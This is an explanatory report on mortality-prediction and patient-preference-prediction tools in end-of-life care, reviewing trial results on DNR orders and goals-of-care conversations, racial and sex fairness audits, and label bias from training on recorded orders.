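A prediction of death can lead to a DNR order. A tool estimates each patient's risk of dying, and the hospital alerts the clinician if the risk is above a certain level. The clinician then talks to the patient, who may decide against CPR.

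Manz, Parikh and colleagues (2020), in *Effect of Integrating Machine Learning Mortality Estimates With Behavioral Nudges to Clinicians*, tested such alerts at nine cancer clinics in Pennsylvania, which started using them at different times in a random order. The tool estimated the risk of death within 180 days from structured data (the coded entries and measurements in a record, not the notes). Every week, clinicians received an email comparing how many end-of-life conversations they and their colleagues had held, and a list of up to six patients with a risk of at least 10%. Unless they had opted out, clinicians also received a text message on the morning of each listed patient's appointment, reminding them to consider a conversation.

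Over 16 weeks, clinicians recorded a conversation at 3.6% of high-risk patients' visits without the alerts and 15.2% with them. Manz, Zhang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-term Effect of Machine Learning–Triggered Behavioral Nudges on Serious Illness Conversations*, followed 20,506 patients in the trial for 40 weeks and found a similar rise, from 3.4% to 13.5%. With the alerts, 7.5% of patients who died had received cancer drugs in their last two weeks, compared with 10.4% without them. Intensive care, hospice use and deaths in hospital did not change significantly. The trial did not report DNR orders.

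It also could not separate the effect of the predictions from the effect of comparing clinicians with their colleagues. Conversations became more common even with patients the tool had not flagged. Later results were weaker. *Clinician- and Patient-Directed Communication Strategies for Patients With Cancer*, a trial with 4,450 high-risk patients, found only a marginal improvement when both clinicians and patients received prompts.

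*Advanced Care Planning for Hospitalized Patients Following Clinician Notification of Patient Mortality* (Chi, Kim and colleagues, 2023) reports code status for patients at one hospital in St. Louis, where researchers messaged doctors about patients with a high predicted risk of death or discharge to hospice. They compared 168 of these patients with 168 similar patients at nearby hospitals. Doctors recorded a discussion about goals of care with 60% of the first group and 16% of the second. At discharge, 20% of the first group and 7% of the second had a DNR order or a similar limit on treatment.

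The alerts may not have caused the difference in code status. Before they began, patients at the St. Louis hospital already had about 2.7 times the odds of leaving with a limit on treatment or with comfort care only, and the ratio was about 2.6 during the alerts. The researchers estimated the alerts' effect as an odds ratio of 1.04, with an interval from 0.30 to 3.95, so a large effect in either direction remains possible.

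The effect of a prediction depends on what clinicians do with it, and an alert about the risk of death can also lead to more treatment. *Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* describes a randomized trial with 15,965 hospital patients, in which software warned doctors about patients whose heart tracings indicated a high risk of death. Within 90 days, 3.6% of patients in the alert group and 4.3% in the comparison group died.

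Most tools of this kind sort patients with decision trees or similar methods, according to *Machine Learning in Palliative Care*. Language models can also make these predictions. *Large Language Models in Drug Discovery and Development* (2024) describes NYUTron, a model trained first on clinical notes and then to predict death, readmission and other outcomes. *Large Language Models in Critical Care Medicine* describes a test in which GPT-4 predicted deaths in hospital after cardiac arrest with an AUC of 0.85, about as well as traditional scores.

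| Tool | What it uses | Language model? |
|---|---|---|
| Pennsylvania cancer tool | Structured data from records | No |
| St. Louis hospital tool | Data from hospital records | No |
| NYUTron | Clinical notes | Yes |
| GPT-4, tested on cardiac arrest patients | 16 facts about the patient and the arrest | Yes |

### Accuracy and effects by race and sex

Tests of how accurately these tools predict death for different groups have had mixed results. *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models* (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) examined two tools at Stanford, neither of them a language model. One was the End-of-Life Index from Epic, which sells record software to hospitals. It calculates risk using a formula with 46 inputs. The other was Stanford's own tool, which combines many decision trees.

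Waiting to see which patients died would have taken too long, so the researchers asked doctors whether they would be surprised if a patient died within a year, or within two years in primary care. They counted a patient as high-risk if the doctor said no. Neither tool's accuracy differed between men and women overall. But among cancer patients in hospital, the Epic index flagged 28 of the 105 whom doctors considered high-risk, and only 2 of the 22 whose records listed them as Hispanic and of "Other" race. It flagged none of the 13 men in that group.

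If a hospital relied on the index, clinicians would get few reminders to talk to these patients. But the numbers are small, some patients appear more than once, and the two doctors who made the judgments could have been wrong about who would die. The audit also can't show how well the tools work for Black patients. The test of Stanford's tool on cancer patients included only three Black patients.

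Larger studies have found smaller differences. Ganta, Kia and colleagues (2024), in *Fairness in Predicting Cancer Mortality Across Racial Subgroups*, tested a model on 43,274 cancer patients and found no statistical evidence of racial bias in its performance. *Early radiology reports and ECG machine measurements* examined predictions of death in intensive care. For Black patients, the average predicted risk differed from the actual death rate by 2.4 percentage points, so the researchers recommended a correction before any hospital used the model. Differences between men and women were modest.

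An accurate tool could narrow a racial gap in DNR orders if the gap exists partly because clinicians raise the subject less often with some patients. Reminding clinicians about every patient above the same level of risk leaves less to their habits. There is some evidence of this from the Pennsylvania trial, where the share of Medicaid patients' visits that included a conversation rose from 0.9% to 5.2%, a larger relative increase than among other patients.

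The same trial found no significant difference in the alerts' effect by race or sex. The test for race was probably imprecise, because clinicians held only 158 conversations before the alerts, about 31 of them with Black patients if conversations were spread evenly over all visits. In St. Louis, doctors recorded discussions with 70% of Black patients in the alert group and 33% in the comparison group, compared with 57% and 14% of White patients. The alerts seem to have worked for both Black and White patients, but the two groups included only 41 Black patients in total, too few to tell whether the effect differed by race.

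Even if Black and White patients had equal numbers of conversations about goals of care, they might not receive equal numbers of do-not-resuscitate orders. *How Do Clinicians Use Quotations in Goals of Care Notes?* covers 1,003 patients at 14 hospitals who had at least one such conversation recorded. Code status changed during the conversation for 31% of Black patients and 37% of White patients. The size of the difference is uncertain because the paper also reports 39% for all patients, which is too high to fit the other two figures when only 3% of patients were neither Black nor White.

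### Predicting what a patient would have chosen

Other researchers want to predict the patient's wishes instead of the risk of death. Most people never write an advance directive, and the directives that exist often don't cover the situation that arises, as *Should Artificial Intelligence-Based Patient Preference Predictors Be Used for Incapacitated Patients?* points out. Relatives then have to guess what the patient would have wanted.

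In 2014, Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a "patient preference predictor" for these cases. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* explains, researchers would survey many people about the treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model, not a language model, would then use characteristics associated with preferences, including age, gender, ethnicity and religion, to estimate what an unconscious patient would most likely choose.

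Critics object that a decision about a patient should rest on that patient's own values, not on what people of the same race or age tend to want. In response, Earp and colleagues proposed a preference predictor based on a language model in *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare*. Developers would train the model further on texts by or about one person, possibly including social media posts, to predict that person's choices. The proposal was purely theoretical, and Earp and colleagues knew of no formal test of such a model.

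### When recorded orders stand in for wishes

Surveys are expensive, and hospitals already have millions of records that show who had a DNR order. A developer might therefore train a predictor on those orders and treat its output as an estimate of what patients want.

Obermeyer and colleagues (2019) found that a similar shortcut caused serious racial bias in a widely used algorithm meant to identify patients who needed extra care. The algorithm predicted health care costs, on the assumption that sicker patients cost more. But less money was spent on Black patients than on equally sick White patients, so even accurate cost predictions made Black patients seem healthier than they were.

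DNR orders are an imperfect measure of patients' wishes for a similar reason, since they miss patients whom nobody asked. In an invented hospital, 50% of group A and 40% of group B do not want CPR. Staff discuss resuscitation with 80% of group A and 50% of group B, regardless of what the patients want, and write a DNR order for everyone who declines CPR.

| Invented patients | Group A | Group B |
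|---|---|---|
| All patients | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Do not want CPR | 500 | 400 |
| Do not want CPR and had a conversation, so have an order | 400 | 200 |
| Do not want CPR but have no order | 100 | 200 |

A predictor trained on these orders will estimate a 40% chance of an order for a typical patient in group A and 20% for one in group B. The groups' wishes differ by only 10 percentage points, and the other 10 points of the gap come from conversations that never took place. If a doctor takes the prediction as an estimate of wishes, an unconscious patient in group B will seem to have an 80% chance of wanting CPR, when the true figure is 60%.

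Testing the predictor on more records from the same hospital would not expose the error, because those records have the same gap. Deleting the patient's group from the records might not remove the error, as the simulation of a treatment gap based on Boston notes showed.

Whether a patient has a planning conversation can depend on the clinician as well as the patient. *The Impact of Race and Physician–Patient Racial Concordance* examined 390,392 hospital stays of seriously ill Medicare patients. Asian clinicians were more likely than others to hold these conversations, and Hispanic clinicians were less likely. Black, White and Hispanic patients were also slightly more likely to have one if their clinician was of the same race. A model trained on recorded orders may therefore learn patterns that partly reflect which clinicians treated the patients.

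A developer could reduce the error by training only on patients who had a recorded conversation. In the invented hospital, this would give the correct figures of 50% and 40%, because staff there choose whom to talk to without regard to what patients want. In a real hospital, patients who are ready to decline CPR may be more likely to raise the subject, so those who had a conversation might not represent the rest.

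A tool that prompts clinicians can also aim to get a patient's decision about CPR recorded, whether the patient accepts or refuses it. *Expected clinical utility of automatable prediction models* analyzed alerts for patients in their last year of life and counted any code status order as a success, including one for full code, which means the patient accepts CPR.

### The proponents' reply

Rid and Wendler's design would avoid the problem in the invented hospital, because they would survey people about what they want instead of using recorded orders. The survey could include people whom no doctor had ever asked about CPR. Earp and colleagues' version would also rely less on group averages, since the evidence would come from the patient's own life. *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction*, a reply to published criticism, accepts that some objections have weight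 but argues that they don't justify abandoning the idea.

Both designs could still reproduce a racial difference that has little to do with what patients value. Mistrust of hospitals, for example, could lead someone to say in a survey that they want CPR. If a patient had written little about illness or death, a personal model might also rely on what the underlying language model had learned about people of the same age, gender or race.

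*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* rejects the personal version and proposes another AI-based predictor. The disagreement is partly about accuracy, which researchers could measure by asking people of different races and genders what treatment they would want, hiding the answers from the model, and comparing its predictions with those of relatives. Earp and colleagues also call for prototypes and a comparison with human surrogates. Even an accurate prediction would help only if clinicians acted on it. In the American cancer cohort, Black patients' stated wishes predicted the care they received less strongly than White patients' did.
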